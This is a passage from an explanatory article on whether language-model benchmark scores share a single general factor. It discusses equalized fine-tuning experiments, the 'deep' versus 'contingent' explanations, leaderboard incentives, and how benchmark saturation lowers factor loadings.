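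After the extra training, the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed much more closely. On average, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 76 per cent before. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 per cent, and the component correlated with the amount of computing power used in the original training both before and after the extra training.

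The general factor became stronger when all the models received the same preparation, so uneven preparation seems to have been hiding a common factor. If the general factor came mainly from developers preparing their models for all the usual tests, equal preparation should have weakened it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what they call model potential, and that the smaller dimensions other researchers find may reflect exposure to particular tasks.

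They also measured how well each model predicted the next word in articles and discussions written in 2025, after all the models had come out. Among models not trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this task before any extra training closely matched the rankings on the 24 benchmarks after it. This suggests that the general factor in these models is close to overall quality as a language model.

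That result may not apply to the best current systems. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold range, so differences in scale were bound to matter. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at the Qwen family, the first component rose to 93 per cent, but models within one family differ mainly in size and version, so one would almost expect a single dimension. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice tests, so some of the improvement in agreement may have come from models learning to answer in that format.

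### One ability, or many improved together?

Epoch AI reduces the remaining question to two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers work on all of these abilities to meet that demand.

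Correlations can't easily separate the two. Suppose, for example, that models have ten unrelated abilities, and a score on each depends partly on the developer's total budget and partly on how much the developer cares about that ability. If the budget accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in each score, all ten scores will correlate .70 with one another. A factor analysis will then find one general factor, with loadings of about .84, that reflects the developer's budget.

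AI has examples of both. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played go better than any person and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many different language tasks. Epoch AI counts the "Claudiness" dimension as slight evidence for the contingent case. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence, though it notes that such training might also improve other abilities.

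Developers also have reasons to work on whatever the benchmarks test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyses their competition as a game and proves that current benchmarks lead to no stable outcome, so at least one developer could always gain by changing its strategy alone. If every model received the same training before the test, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, there would be a single stable outcome under mild conditions, and it would rank the models by their underlying quality. The proof concerns incentives, so it can't show how much of the general factor comes from developers chasing scores, but it makes the contingent explanation more plausible.

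Epoch AI suggests testing the two possibilities with a benchmark of an unusual task that no model has trained on. A high correlation with general capability would favour the deep case. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. ARC-AGI-1 was a reasonable candidate when it was new, but it is probably too familiar to leading models now. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample of unusual tasks.

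Experiments would be more convincing than further correlations. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,464 models, one for each combination of original model and benchmark, and tested each on the benchmark it was trained for. Testing them on the other 23 benchmarks would show how far the gains spread. If training in mathematics also improved scores on medicine and common sense, that would support the deep case, provided the gains didn't come only from familiarity with multiple-choice questions. Gains confined to mathematics would support the contingent case.

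Kearns proposes altering the circuits linked to an ability inside a model and measuring how its scores change. Thomson had no way to do this with people. If disabling one small part of a network lowered scores on every benchmark, that part might be a common cause, or it might only handle something basic, such as reading the question. If disabling each part affected a different set of benchmarks, the network would look more like Thomson's model.

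The deep case is possible but unproven until someone does such experiments. Training scale is the best-supported single contributor to the general factor, and it is consistent with either case, because more computing power could raise one ability or many.

### The population and the tests

The general factor also depends on which models and tests researchers include. The ADeLe Team says that using factor analysis to discover abilities requires a stable population and varied tests. In its view, human studies easily meet the first condition because the structure of people's abilities changes little over time, and researchers have worked for decades to meet the second, but studies of AI have trouble with both.

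Factors depend on differences among the models tested, and developers keep replacing those models. In 2019, models differed greatly in whether they could write a coherent page, and tests of that ability could have produced a factor. Nearly all current models can do it, so that factor would disappear even though the ability remains. An ability that no model has yet would not produce a factor either. The ADeLe Team thinks differences in the models and the tests help explain why one study of language models found three factors and another found only one.

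Language models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder, though the team also considers it inconsistent to believe both. If every model were good at algebra and bad at mazes, with the same gap between the two, each would be jagged, but factor analysis could still find a single factor.

The variety of tests affects the results. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) counts the principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance in different sets of scores. Two are enough for the 57 subjects of MMLU, which all use the same kind of multiple-choice question, but 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards require eight. Part of the increase comes from having twice as many tests and from combining results from different organisations, but a narrow set of tests clearly makes models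 look simpler than they are.

A general factor still appears, however, when the battery is wide. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with gaps where nobody had tested a model. The first component follows general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it in the reported scores. Two components gave the best predictions of scores that the researchers had hidden. Models may still differ in more than two ways. When scores are missing, a method that estimates more dimensions can easily mistake noise for a pattern, so adding a real but weak third dimension may make predictions worse.

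### What saturation does to a loading

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark vary less, which lowers the benchmark's loading on the general factor even though the questions and the ability they require stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and would load .80 if its scores contained no error. When the models average 70 per cent and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the error from having only 400 questions is about 2.3 points, and the observed loading is .78. Later the models average 96 per cent, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The error is now also about 1 point, so about half of the observed variance is noise and the loading falls to .57. If the standard deviation of the true scores shrinks to half a point, the loading falls to .36.

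Saturation may account for some of the decline that Krakauer reports. Average scores on his five benchmarks rose from 59 per cent in the second period to 80 per cent in the third. When models approach the top of one benchmark before another, the correlation between the two falls, even if scores on both depend on a single ability. Krakauer recognises the general problem, and describes how the battery keeps changing as researchers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones.

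The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, the leading models all scored close to zero, so their scores could hardly correlate with anything. About six months later, the best score was almost perfect. For the strongest systems, the benchmark could provide a useful loading only in the few months between. It can do so for a while longer in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup, where the leading models' scores still differ widely.

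Researchers can restore the variation in scores by including older and smaller models, but then the correlations will largely reflect date and size again. Comparing only the best models released in the same few months avoids that problem but leaves a handful of systems with nearly the same scores. The most useful sample would probably be many models of different sizes, all released within a few months of one another and tested on benchmarks hard enough that even the largest models fail many of the questions.
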